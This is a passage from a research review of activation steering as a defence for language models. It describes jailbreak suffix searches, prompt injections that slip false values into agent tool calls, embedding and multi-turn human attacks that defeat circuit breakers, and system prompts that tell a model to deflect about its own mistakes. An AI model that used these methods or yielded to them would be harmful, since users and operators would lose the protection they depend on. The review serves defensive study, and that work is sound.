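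Even the steering field made Mistral refuse a fifth of these harmless requests, up from under 2%. More steps made jailbreaks less successful and over-refusal more common on all three models, but beyond roughly 16 to 32 steps the extra protection was small. A simpler version on Mistral, with one linear correction in place of the 20 steps, scored 8.1% against GCG and refused 24% of the harmless requests, so the steering field adds fairly little to what a linear method can do.

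The researchers expect the method to struggle with ciphers and other encodings, because adding a direction to the activations from a plain request may never produce activations like those from an encoded one. They did not test such attacks. AlphaSteer's largest failure, on Llama-3.1-8B, was against a cipher.

### How strong the adaptive suffix test was

The team then tested adaptive attacks on Mistral-7B with two versions of GCG. The first optimised suffixes with the steering switched on, and the second also had access to the steering network. The final loss is the quantity that each search was designed to minimise.

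| Setting | StrongREJECT score | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.34% | 0.33 |
| Steering, attacker doesn't adapt | 7.10% | – |
| Steering, adaptive search | 12.55% | 0.96 |
| Steering, search that also uses the steering network | 15.54% | 0.82 |

The score more than doubled but stayed at about a quarter of the undefended level. Taken at face value, this means the steering partly protected against suffixes made to defeat it, as well as those made for another target.

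The losses suggest that the search was not very thorough. The second search minimised the first search's loss plus an extra term that can't be negative, yet still reached a lower value (0.82 against 0.96). Its suffixes were therefore better on average even by the first search's loss. The first search missed them, perhaps because it stopped too early or got stuck. A longer search or several restarts could well raise both scores, but the paper gives no search budget, so this is hard to judge.

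The test also covered only one model and one kind of attack, a gradient-based kind that Nasr and colleagues consider unreliable on text. It didn't include prompt-rewriting attackers or human testers who adapted to the steering, so it seems fair to read 15.54% as a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve. The team didn't run the same adaptive searches on rerouting or latent adversarial training, so the near tie on fixed attacks may not hold once the attacker adapts.

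### CounterSteer and hidden instructions

The most thorough adaptive tests of any steering defence concern prompt injection. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) uses steering to stop AI agents, which are models that call tools such as email or web search, from following instructions hidden in what the tools return. Russinovich tested the defence on five open-weight models of 8 to 106 billion parameters.

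The steering vector comes from pairs of cases in which the model either followed or resisted a hidden instruction. While the model reads a tool's output, the software subtracts the vector from every token of that output and then restores the activation's original length:

h' = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here d is the direction, α is the strength, and σ adjusts for how much activations normally vary along d. If the activation h is (3, 4), d is (1, 0) and ασ is 3, subtraction gives (0, 4). Rescaling that to the original length of 5 gives (0, 5), so the edit changes only the activation's direction.

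CounterSteer has no detector, so an attacker can't avoid it by making a prompt look harmless, as can happen with conditional steering. To pass a causal test, a candidate direction also had to make the model follow hidden instructions less often when subtracted and more often when added, although on one model the undefended rate was already 100% and couldn't rise. One rejected direction separated attacks cleanly from other text but had no effect when used for steering, with attack success at 29.9% in one condition and 30.3% in the other. A direction that detects jailbreaks well may likewise be useless for stopping them.

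On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against fixed attacks as they carry out tasks, steering reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.5% to 7.9% on gpt-oss-20b and from 48.9% to 7.2% on Qwen3-30B. Both models still completed about 94% as many ordinary tasks as before. Performance fell more when the model had to reason about the steered text itself. When the researcher placed test questions inside a steered passage, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 11 percentage points and its score for following instructions fell by 15.

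Several attackers then adapted to the defence:

| Attacker | Model | No defence | CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDojo, which rewrites the injection over six rounds | gpt-oss-20b | 67.3% | 17.5% |
| AutoDojo | Qwen3-30B | 73.0% | 18.8% |
| Gradient search with the exact steering vector | gpt-oss-20b | 22 of 52 | 2 of 52 |
| Search over wordings, to change an argument | gpt-oss-20b | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 |

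CounterSteer was most effective against tool hijacking, in which the hidden text makes the agent call a tool the attacker chose. A search over wordings succeeded in only 3 of 18 such cases. AutoDojo's rewriting also gained little on gpt-oss-20b, because its four unmodified starting texts already accounted for 14.7 of the 17.5 percentage points. The gradient attack was a weak test of the defence, because on the undefended model its optimised suffixes did no better than plain injections, which succeeded in 26 of 52 cases.

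The main failure was parameter manipulation, in which the agent calls the right tool but fills in a value that the attacker chose, such as a different payee. The successful attacks were worded as mild corrections and claimed no authority, whereas most of the examples used to build the vector did claim authority. Simple classifiers couldn't predict from the activations on the retrieved text whether the model would adopt the false value. They could detect this once the model was writing the value, but steering at that point made no clear difference, as attacks succeeded in 4 of 65 cases with steering and 5 without it. Russinovich found that the model first quotes the hidden sentence in its own reasoning and then acts on that quotation, which is outside the text that CounterSteer edits.

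SecAlign, a defence trained into the model's weights, did far better on this weakness. The same search over wordings succeeded in only 1 of 18 cases, although SecAlign's training had included the kinds of wording the search used. SecAlign's advantage over CounterSteer was clear only when the attacker adapted. On fixed AgentDojo attacks the two were statistically indistinguishable, with 9 of 180 attacks succeeding against SecAlign and 12 against CounterSteer.

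Some of these failures probably carry over to refusal. A refusal vector fitted to openly harmful requests could miss a bland rewording, and a vector applied only to the prompt could miss a decision the model makes while reasoning. The good results carry over less easily, because CounterSteer relies on knowing which tokens came from a tool, and the agent seldom needs to obey those tokens. A jailbreak arrives in the user's message, which the model is supposed to follow, so a defender can't suppress instructions there without damaging ordinary use.

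### Later tests of rerouting

Other researchers have tested circuit breakers much harder than anyone has tested refusal steering. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) optimised the input embeddings and reached 100% attack success on both published models. The original tests had found 15.7% for Mistral and 9.6% for Llama-3. The same method also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers. The result is a reason to doubt the original figures for embedding attacks, but it is little evidence of what someone could do through a chat window, because the method requires the model's weights.

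The human tests are more relevant to ordinary misuse. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) found that people using several turns of conversation had a success rate 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than six automated attacks combined. They tested three open defences, including rerouting and latent adversarial training. Each tester had at most 30 minutes per request and saw only the model's replies. The comparison isn't exact because up to three people could try each request, while the automated attacks had a single turn.

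Nasr and colleagues ran the newest of these evaluations and report the worst result for circuit breakers, a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the 12 defences they tested failed more than 90% of the time, but none of the 12 was a steering method.

Zou and colleagues helped their critics Schwinn and Geisler with the evaluation. Li and colleagues, who were also critics, sent Zou's group their results before publication.

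The attack success rates of 100% against rerouting and 15.54% against the steering field are not comparable. The first comes from a learned attacker with a large budget, and the second from a suffix search of unknown length, scored by a different judge. Where the tests do match, the two defences stop about the same share of attacks. It is therefore reasonable to expect that steering would also fail badly against the attackers that defeated rerouting, though no one has yet run that test.

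### Evidence from deployment

None of these studies includes evidence from a public product that uses steering as a safeguard. Russinovich uses "deployed" to describe the defence with the settings he fixed for his tests, which he ran on open-weight models in benchmark environments. His strongest evidence from real attackers comes from replaying texts that had succeeded against other models in a public contest. On gpt-oss-20b, these texts worked in 128 of 2,052 cases without the defence and in none with it. But this is another fixed test, because the attackers couldn't change their texts in response to the defence.

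Speed doesn't seem to be the obstacle. CounterSteer had no measurable effect on speed, and the steering field took 0.08 seconds for a single prompt. But a company needs access to a model's activations to steer it, so it can't steer a model it can only reach through another firm's interface.

The closest case to a product is Cygnet, a closed model from Gray Swan AI that uses a trained defence rather than steering. No automated attack succeeded against it in the original tests, but human testers in Li and colleagues' study succeeded on 70.4% of requests. They succeeded more often against Cygnet than against the openly published rerouted model, even though Cygnet had looked safer under automated attack.

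## Tests of steered values and character traits under adversarial prompts

When a defender steers a model towards honesty or conscientiousness instead of refusal, the test is whether its replies still show the trait under attack. Most models have some of the trait before any steering, so a good test scores both the steered and unsteered models on the same prompts, before and after the attack. Without the unsteered scores, it's hard to tell whether an attack cancelled the steering or changed what the model would have said anyway.

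### Reworded yes-or-no questions

Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested whether steering towards a persona survives small changes to the question. They used five models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters and six personas, including conscientiousness, religious belief and a drive for self-improvement. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions, of which they kept 100 for testing. They compared difference of means with three other ways of computing the steering:

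- The PCA method uses only the leading direction from a principal component analysis of the example activations.
- Inference-time intervention (ITI) trains a linear classifier to recognise the trait and uses the classifier's weights as the vector.
- ODESteer learns a function that gives each activation its own correction, much like the steering field tested on refusal.

Three programs then reworded the test questions by swapping in synonyms, misspelling words or replacing words with a language model's suggestions. An automatic similarity score was meant to keep the meaning the same.

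The study's two robustness measures depend on how much steering changes the answer. Let L(x) be the log-odds of the answer that expresses the trait, which is log[P(trait answer) / P(other answer)]. The steering gain is

G(x) = L_steered(x) − L_unsteered(x)

For an original question x and its reworded version x′:

- Directional robustness is the share of questions with G(x′) > 0, where steering still pushes towards the trait.
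- Strength reduction is the share with G(x′) < G(x), where steering has less effect than before. Any decrease counts, however small.

Both measures cover only questions where the steered model originally gave the trait answer a probability above 30%.

Le and Le report that directional robustness fell by up to 64 percentage points, though their full results include one drop of 65. The 64-point drop occurred on Qwen3-14B with a PCA vector for self-improvement, which steered the model in the intended direction on 74% of the original questions and 10% of the reworded ones. Le and Le conclude that steering is brittle whichever method produces the vector.

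### Whether the rewordings defeated the steering

The search for rewordings tried to lower the probability of the trait answer, not the steering gain. It can succeed without weakening the steering at all, as these invented numbers show:

| Question | Unsteered log-odds | Steered log-odds | Gain | Steered probability of trait answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 3 | 2 | 95% |
| Rewording A | −4 | −2 | 2 | 12% |
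| Rewording B | −2 | −2 | 0 | 12% |

Both rewordings count as successful attacks, but only B cancelled the steering. Under A, the vector adds as much as before, but the model's answer without steering has changed.

On Qwen3-30B, steering for conscientiousness barely changed the average probability of the trait answer, which was 94% without steering and 93% or 94% with it, depending on the method. The attacks still succeeded on about 90% of questions, so they seem mostly to have changed the model's ordinary answers rather than undone the steering. The largest drops in directional robustness are weak evidence for a similar reason. In the case of the 64-point drop, steering had raised the average probability of the trait answer only from 80% to 81%.

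The two robustness measures are better evidence than the attack success rate because they compare the steered and unsteered answers to the same reworded question. But they also need a reference point. If rewording changed the gain at random, the gain would fall on about half of the questions, so a strength reduction of 50% may mean very little. The strength reduction was below 50% in 13 of 24 tests on Qwen3-4B. On Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-14B, it was usually well above 50% and often over 80%.

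The clearest sign of a real loss comes from cases where steering had a noticeable effect before rewording. On Llama-3.2-3B, the ITI vector for conscientiousness raised the average probability of the trait answer from 73% to 81%. After rewording, directional robustness fell from 86% to 49%, and the gain shrank on 98% of questions. Even here, some of the decrease may come from how the search selects rewordings. It keeps those with low steered log-odds, which are the unsteered log-odds plus the gain, so it tends to pick rewordings where the gain happens to be low.

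Running the same search against the unsteered model would help separate these explanations. Le and Le report that model's average probability only on the original questions. If its answers changed as easily as the steered model's, the result would mostly show that small models are sensitive to wording. If they changed much more easily, steering would have offered some protection. Testing random rewordings would also show how much the gain varies by chance.

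In a separate experiment, Le and Le tested LayerNavigator, which chooses where to steer by scoring each layer on how well a set of training questions separates the trait from its opposite. When they reworded the training questions, its top choice moved by up to 17 layers according to their summary, and by 20 or 21 in a few of the full results. This is a problem for a defender whose training questions don't resemble what users write, but a user can't cause it by rewording a prompt, because the defender chooses the layer beforehand. Computing the vectors from reworded questions restored some of the lost steering effect for difference of means and PCA on the larger models, but LayerNavigator often didn't pick the layer where the new vectors worked best.

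### Honesty and compassion under hostile system prompts

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested whole replies instead of yes-or-no answers, on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They attacked the models through a malicious system prompt, the text that sets a model's role before the user speaks. In the honesty test, the prompt gave the model a job and a mistake it had supposedly made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and told it to deflect questions about the mistake. A second test used prompts that made the model dismissive towards people in distress.

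The team compared three ways of applying a vector. Let ρ be the projection of a token's activation onto the unit-length trait direction v, and let m be a classifier's boundary between replies with and without the trait.

- Fixed steering adds the same amount to every token.
- Steering to a target moves a token to a set value s if ρ < m, and otherwise leaves it alone: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v.
- Steering to a mirror point reflects the token across the boundary if ρ < m: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v, where α = 1 gives a full reflection.

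With invented values of m = 2, s = 6, α = 1 and a fixed addition of 3, the methods give these new projections:

| Projection before steering | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| −1 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| −8 | −5 | 6 | 12 |

The prompt in the last row pushes hard against the trait. A fixed vector can't make up for this, but the other two methods correct more when the push is stronger. They also leave the first token unchanged, which should do less damage to replies that already show the trait.

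On Llama, all three methods recovered much of the lost trait. A language model judge scored the steered replies about 62 to 77 out of 100 for honesty, about 71 to 78 for compassion, and 87 to 95 for coherence. The best results came from steering at layers 26 and 29 of 80. These scores are the best from a sweep over layers and strengths, so they may be a little higher than a defender would get by choosing the settings in advance.

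The methods differed more in their side effects. In 5-turn conversations testing honesty and 10-turn conversations testing compassion, fixed steering made the model repeat itself heavily, both within replies and across turns. The two selective methods kept the traits with much less repetition. Fixed steering also lowered general benchmark scores the most, and the mirror method lowered them the least.

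This is encouraging evidence that the defence works against one kind of malicious prompt, but it had a considerable advantage. Herbster and colleagues computed the honesty vector from pairs of system prompts that differed only in a closing instruction to be truthful or to deflect, and the test prompts used the same kind of instruction. The malicious prompts were also fixed.

The same honesty direction did work in some settings where the dishonesty had other causes. It reduced deception in *Among Us*, a game in which some players' roles require them to lie, and restored honesty in a model that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. Playing *Among Us* is a form of role-play, but the pressure to lie comes from the game's rules rather than a jailbreak.

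### A minimum level for the Assistant persona

Role-play jailbreaks ask the model to become someone else, so another possible defence is to hold the model to its usual character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) does this with a direction that separates a model's default Assistant persona from the other identities that it can adopt. The method, called activation capping, sets a minimum τ for the projection onto this axis. For an axis v of length one, the rule amounts to

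h′ = h + max(0, τ − ρ)v

Capping raises the projection to τ if it is below τ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With τ = 2, the four tokens in the last table would end at 4, 2, 2 and 2. Capping makes the smallest correction that reaches the minimum, while steering to a target moves the activation well past the boundary.

To choose the minimum projection, τ, the researchers recorded projections from 912,000 samples in which the models answered questions as the Assistant or in other identities. They set τ at the 25th percentile, which is close to the average for ordinary Assistant replies. If ordinary replies vary evenly around that average, about half of them will fall below τ, so capping probably makes small changes to normal text too.

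Capping a single layer did not produce useful effects, so the researchers had to cap several at once. This may be because later layers attend to the role-play instructions again and restore the shift that an earlier correction removed.

In principle, the minimum undoes any push away from the Assistant, however strong. This could help against persona templates, where refusal steering gave inconsistent results. But it corrects only movement along the axis, and it helps only if the Assistant would refuse the request. The rule also can't distinguish a persona that an attacker uses to get harmful help from a villain that a novelist has asked for if both lower the projection equally, so it could make the model play fictional characters badly, a side effect comparable to over-refusal.

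### A separate channel for control

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran adaptive attacks on several kinds of steering, including difference-of-means vectors. Their main proposal is a model built to be steered from the start of training. They argue that ordinary models are easy to divert because instructions and other text arrive through the same input.

Their argument starts from how a model predicts text. Suppose the training data come from two kinds of source, f, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label, the model has to work out the source from the preceding text c:

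P(next word | c) = Σ_f P(next word | c, f) · P(f | c)

Whoever writes the context c can influence P(f | c), the probability of a feature f such as the text's source. Suppose a certain formal word has a probability of 90% in Wikipedia text and 10% in Reddit text. If the context makes the two sources equally likely, the word's probability is 50%. If a few chatty sentences cut the probability of Wikipedia to 5%, the word's probability falls to 14%. A model that receives "Wikipedia" as a separate input doesn't have to infer the source from the context, so the word's probability stays near 90%. This is closely related to the Bayesian account of many-shot prompting, in which the examples in the prompt determine the persona. A separate input would set the persona directly instead.

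The team trained a model called Mancelle-3B on this principle, which they call conditional pretraining:

1. They divided documents into segments and used a sparse autoencoder to label each segment with features of its content. After merging similar features, they had 844.
2. A separate part of the model, the encoder, reads the labels for a segment. The part that writes text can read the encoder's output but can't change it.
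3. They cut documents at 15% of the boundaries between segments and joined the pieces to parts of other documents. The preceding text then became a poor guide to what follows, so the model had to rely on the labels.
4. When nobody steers the model, it predicts the labels for the next segment itself.

To steer it, an operator changes the labels, either with a vector computed from example texts or with a one-sentence description of the concept.

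The attack tests used 50 concepts, with 10 ordinary instructions for each. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept. The attackers tried to remove the concept while keeping the reply fluent, and they optimised every attack against the steered model. The first attack was a suffix search, in which a language model proposed up to eight suffixes after seeing the replies. The second used a small model trained by reinforcement learning for each concept. The third used soft prompts made of four optimised input vectors, like those in the embedding attacks on rerouting.

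The table gives the average concept score before and after each attack. LoRA here is a small fine-tune for each concept.

| Steering | Model | Suffix search | Trained attacker | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control channel, from examples | Mancelle-3B | 1.33 → 1.23 | 1.38 → 1.33 | 1.30 → 1.06 |
| Control channel, from a description | Mancelle-3B | 1.16 → 1.02 | 1.18 → 1.16 | 1.21 → 0.97 |
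| Instruction in the prompt | Qwen2.5-3B | 1.24 → 0.32 | 1.22 → 0.27 | 1.25 → 0.56 |
| Instruction in the prompt | SmolLM3-3B | 1.22 → 0.24 | 1.20 → 0.35 | 1.22 → 0.41 |
| LoRA | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.95 → 0.51 | 0.97 → 0.49 | 0.95 → 0.39 |
| Difference of means | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.87 → 0.73 | 0.87 → 0.68 | 0.89 → 0.59 |
| Difference of means | SmolLM3-3B | 0.55 → 0.41 | 0.57 → 0.45 | 0.58 → 0.31 |
| Difference of means | Pythia-2.8B | 0.50 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.45 | 0.48 → 0.41 |

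Under the suffix search, the control channel kept 92% of its score with examples and 88% with a description. The suffixes largely cancelled the prompt instructions, which kept only 26% of their score on Qwen and 19% on SmolLM3, both more capable models than Mancelle.

The result for difference of means on Qwen is fairly good news for ordinary activation steering. The vector scored well below the prompt instruction before the attacks but higher than it after all three, although the soft prompts left only a slight gap. It also held up better than LoRA, which changes the weights. The LoRA models had not been trained to resist attacks, so that comparison is weak evidence about defences such as rerouting. Text produced with the vector was also less fluent, scoring about 0.85 out of 2, compared with about 1.6 for the other two methods.

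### Why weak steering can look robust

The difference-of-means vectors kept 71% to 84% of their scores under the suffix search, which sounds close to the control channel's 88% to 92%. But the models score about 0.3 with no steering at all, because some replies touch on the concept anyway. An attack on a steered score of 0.5 may have little more than 0.2 to remove. A better measure subtracts the unsteered score u:

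share of the steering effect kept = (score after attack − u) / (score before attack − u)

| Steering | Model | Share of score kept | Share of effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control channel, from examples | Mancelle-3B | 92% | 91% |
| Control channel, from a description | Mancelle-3B | 88% | 84% |
| Difference of means | Qwen2.5-3B | 84% | 76% |
| Difference of means | SmolLM3-3B | 75% | 46% |
| Difference of means | Pythia-2.8B | 71% | 36% |
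| Instruction in the prompt | Qwen2.5-3B | 26% | 3% |
| Instruction in the prompt | SmolLM3-3B | 19% | None |

The last column is only a rough calculation from the published averages. The unsteered scores come from a larger set of 100 concepts, and a suffix that discourages a concept could also lower the unsteered score. Still, the vectors on SmolLM3 and Pythia look much less robust by this measure. In an extreme case, a vector from a linear classifier on Pythia kept 104% of its score against soft prompts, but that score had started at 0.32, about the level of an unsteered reply.

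Castillo and colleagues address this problem in the trained-attacker test by counting only concepts that a method had clearly steered. A concept had to start with a score of at least 1 and reasonable fluency, and it counted as broken if its score fell by 0.5 or more without a similar loss of fluency. By this standard, difference of means had steered only 12 of the 50 concepts on Qwen, and the attacker broke 6 of them. The attacker broke 3 of 10 on SmolLM3 and 1 of 6 on Pythia. For the control channel, it broke 2 of 37 concepts with examples and 1 of 33 with descriptions. It broke almost every concept steered by an instruction, 37 of 39 on Qwen and 36 of 38 on SmolLM3.

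The vectors were weak because stronger ones degraded the text. On Pythia, doubling the strength from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82 but lowered a combined score for fluency and instruction-following from 1.01 to 0.25. The team therefore attacked each method at the strength that best balanced concept score and fluency.

In Le and Le's study, by contrast, weak steering made attacks look more damaging. They counted an attack as successful when the trait answer became unlikely, even if steering had contributed almost nothing to that answer. Steering may have contributed so little partly because they added a PCA vector of length one at a strength of 1. Castillo and colleagues found a typical activation length of 127 at the layer where they steered Qwen2.5-3B. The models and layers differ, but an addition of the size Le and Le used would often be less than 1% of the activation's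 length.

### How much of the result is due to the channel

Mancelle's training included 361,000 conversations whose replies followed an unusual concept, so its robustness might come more from those examples than from the separate channel. To check this, the team fine-tuned Pythia on the same conversations with the concept written into the prompt. The fine-tuned Pythia's score fell from 1.66 to 1.41 under the suffix search, still above Mancelle's 1.23. It did much worse under the stronger attacks, falling to 1.14 with the trained attacker and 0.56 with soft prompts. Training on steered conversations therefore seems to explain a good deal of the resistance to simple suffixes, while the channel and the earlier training matter more against the stronger attacks.

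A smaller experiment supports this. The team trained a 400-million-parameter model with the channel and an ordinary model of nearly the same size on the same data. After the suffix, trained-attacker and soft-prompt attacks, the model with the channel scored 1.25 to 1.50 when steered from examples. No method on the ordinary model scored above 0.83.

The protection largely disappears if the attacker can write directly into the model's activations. Each input word also feeds vectors into 14 of Mancelle's layers. When the attacker could set those vectors freely, the concept score fell from 1.33 to 0.38. Subtracting the concept's direction from the activations removed 39% of the score while the text was still reasonably fluent, compared with 51% to 65% for difference-of-means steering. Neither attack is possible through an ordinary prompt, but a prompt might influence the labels that the model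 predicts for itself. Castillo and colleagues list this as a possible weakness, though they expect it to require access to the weights.

The channel has to be part of pretraining, so a company can't add it to an existing model. Mancelle-3B scored 35% on MMLU, compared with 39% for the fine-tuned Pythia and 57% for Qwen2.5-3B. Nobody has tried the method on a large model.

These results are hard to apply to safety mainly because the steered concepts are themes, such as electrical connections or database operations, which a model can work into a reply about almost anything. Honesty shows only when a model could deceive or make a mistake. A harmful request also pushes a model to abandon a safety value, but not a theme. Herbster and colleagues tested real values against fixed prompts, while Castillo and colleagues tested themes against adapting attackers. A test of honesty steering against an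 attacker who keeps revising the system prompt would combine the two.

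## Experiments in which steering for another purpose weakens refusal

Operators also steer models for purposes that have little to do with safety, such as reducing needless refusals, setting an output format or changing the model's personality. Several teams have tested the same model on the same harmful requests with and without this steering. The steered model was often easier to jailbreak, even when the steering vector came from only harmless examples.

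### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, ask whether a steering method changes only the behaviour it targets, a property they call specificity. They divide it into three kinds:

- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic.
- Control specificity means that the model keeps behaviour closely related to the target. If the target is fewer refusals of harmless requests, the related behaviour is refusal of harmful ones.
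- Robust specificity means that the related behaviour also survives a change in the inputs, such as a jailbreak wrapped around the harmful request.

Each value, Δ, is the score with steering minus the score without it, so a negative value means steering made performance worse. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks and found that two had at least partly tested control specificity and none had tested robust specificity.

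### Steering against over-refusal

Goyal and Daumé compared five ways to make a model refuse fewer harmless requests that sound harmful:

- Difference of means works as before, with compliant replies minus refusals.
- A linear probe uses a classifier's weights as the vector, like ITI in the persona tests.
- A supervised steering vector comes from an optimiser, which adjusts the vector until adding it makes the compliant replies likely.
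- ReFT-r1 combines the aims of the probe and the supervised vector, and adds more of the vector where the activation already points along it.
- Partial orthogonalisation, the technique behind the Surgical method in the AdaSteer tests, computes a direction w_f for false refusals and a direction w_t for justified ones. It then removes some of their overlap and projects the result out of the activations.

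If w_t has length one, the direction that partial orthogonalisation projects out is

w = w_f − λ(w_f · w_t)w_t

With λ = 1, w is orthogonal to w_t, so removing w should not affect justified refusals. To give the other four methods similar protection, the researchers added harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, to the examples that the vector should steer the model towards. They also chose steering strengths that kept compliance with harmful requests low.

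They then tested harmful requests from JailbreakBench, first as written and then with 25 jailbreaks from a public collection for each of 100 requests. A model trained to detect harmful content scored the replies. The top row gives the share of safe replies without steering, and the other rows give the change in percentage points. In each cell, the first number is for plain requests and the second for jailbroken ones.

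| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97% / 55% | 88% / 60% | 95% / 92% | 92% / 60% |
| Difference of means | −4 / −28 | −2 / −16 | −8 / −15 | +4 / −16 |
| Linear probe | −10 / −30 | −3 / −14 | −8 / −8 | +4 / −12 |
| Supervised vector | +1 / −19 | +5 / −5 | −3 / −9 | +4 / −16 |
| ReFT-r1 | −3 / −23 | −3 / −18 | −7 / −11 | +4 / −15 |
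| Partial orthogonalisation | −3 / −25 | +5 / −12 | +1 / −9 | +4 / −10 |

In 19 of the 20 cases, steering reduced safety more on jailbroken requests than on plain ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe cut safe replies to jailbroken requests from 55% to 25%, while raising the share of harmless but suspicious requests that the model answered from 84% to 94%.

On Qwen, the supervised vector hardly reduced over-refusal and lowered MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%, although it appears to be the safest method there. Partial orthogonalisation gave a better balance. It reduced over-refusal on all four models and was the least damaging method under jailbreaks on Gemma.

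Protecting harmful refusals during training made little difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, the four methods that add a vector lost 27 to 32 points under jailbreaks without this protection and 19 to 30 points with it. Most of the improvement came from the supervised vector. On a harder set of harmless requests, however, the protected version increased over-refusal, which the unprotected version had reduced.

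To explain the pattern, Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations at the last token of each prompt along the two main directions of variation. Jailbroken harmful requests lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A vector that pushes activations towards compliance can therefore make the model answer jailbroken requests while it still refuses plain harmful ones.

The worked example of fixed steering shows how this could happen. Suppose again that the model refuses when an activation's refusal component is at least 6, and that steering subtracts 2.

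| Prompt | Before steering | After steering | Steered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 10 | 8 | Refuses |
| Harmful request, jailbreak removes 3 | 7 | 5 | Answers |
| Harmless request that sounds harmful | 7 | 5 | Answers |

The unsteered model refuses all three. A test on plain harmful requests would show no loss of safety, because those requests started furthest from the point where the model stops refusing. A plot of two directions out of thousands can't establish that this is the cause, but the explanation fits the results.

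The same weakness appeared in a task unrelated to refusal. Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The steered models answered about as well as before when given no text, but irrelevant text misled them more often. With irrelevant text, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 46% to between 21% and 25%, depending on the method.

Goyal and Daumé suggest tuning the vector or its strength on jailbroken requests. They didn't test this, and they warn that it may not work against new attacks.

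### Steering towards compliance or JSON

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, studied a developer who steers a model to make it more useful, and an attacker who can only send prompts. They use "steering externalities" for the unintended loss of safety that results. They built two vectors from harmless data:

- The compliance vector came from 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with a refusal and a compliant opening. The software added it at nine layers.
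- The format vector came from 400 questions with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured data format. At one layer, the software moved each activation's projection onto this vector to the average for prompts that asked for JSON.

Both vectors worked as intended. On Gemma-7B, the compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the format vector raised valid JSON output from 69% to 81%.

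The researchers then attacked Llama-2-7B with PAIR, TAP and CoP (Composition of Principles). CoP uses another language model to rewrite a request by combining persuasion strategies. All three attacks revised their prompts based on the steered model's replies. The requests came from HarmBench, and its classifier scored the results.

| Attack | Requests | No steering | Compliance vector | Format vector |
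|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |

The PAIR and TAP results are weak evidence on their own. Under TAP, the compliance vector raised successes from 10 to 17 out of 50, and the format vector raised them to 13, which could be chance. The CoP result is much stronger evidence, because the compliance vector added 72 successes out of 400 and the format vector added 47.

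Steering also reduced safety without any jailbreak. With compliance steering, Llama-3-8B answered 38.5% of plain harmful requests, up from 2%. With format steering, Llama-2-7B answered 11.5%, up from 0%. A test of control specificity would have detected these losses, but not most of those that Goyal and Daumé found.

On another set of harmful requests, compliance steering lowered Llama-3-8B's refusal rate according to both judges, but their scores differed widely. The rate fell from 25% to 11% by one judge's scoring and from 86% to 30% by the other's.

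Xiong and colleagues argue that steering matters most at the start of a reply, which tends to determine whether the model refuses or answers. They compared the next-token probabilities of the steered and unsteered models and found the largest differences in the first few tokens. This fits their explanation but doesn't show that those early changes caused the harmful replies.

They also propose a repair called STEER-BIND. It computes the compliance vector from 50 harmless requests with compliant replies and 50 harmful requests with refusals. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

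| Measure | No steering | Compliance vector | STEER-BIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Plain harmful requests answered | 4% | 36% | 5% |
| Success rate of CoP | 73% | 93% | 76% |

The slightly different rates for plain requests come from the paper's separate report on the repair. STEER-BIND removed most of the damage, even under attack, whereas similar protection in Goyal and Daumé's study did little against jailbreaks. This may be because STEER-BIND steers less. The unsteered model refused only 2% of harmless requests, so the test can't show whether the repaired vector would still help a model with a serious over-refusal problem. Xiong and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it covers only one model and one attack.

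### Personality vectors and their overlap with refusal

A steering vector's effect on safety is hard to predict from its name. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested trait vectors on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using two simple jailbreak templates. Depending on the trait, steering raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made the models easier to jailbreak. Vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for hostility to LGBTQ people made them harder to jailbreak. Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed attack success by less than 15 points.

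The team then checked whether each vector's overlap with the refusal direction r predicted its effect. They measured the effect as the change in attack success per unit of steering strength:

slope = [ASR(1.5) − ASR(−1.5)] / 3

ASR(m) is the attack success rate at strength m, and a negative strength steers away from the trait. For each model, they fitted a straight line relating this slope to cos(v, r), where v is the trait vector.

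| Model | Change in slope per unit of cosine | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5 | 2% |
| Llama-2-7B | −36.5 | 87% |
| Gemma-7B | −82.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −125.2 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −180.7 | 91% |
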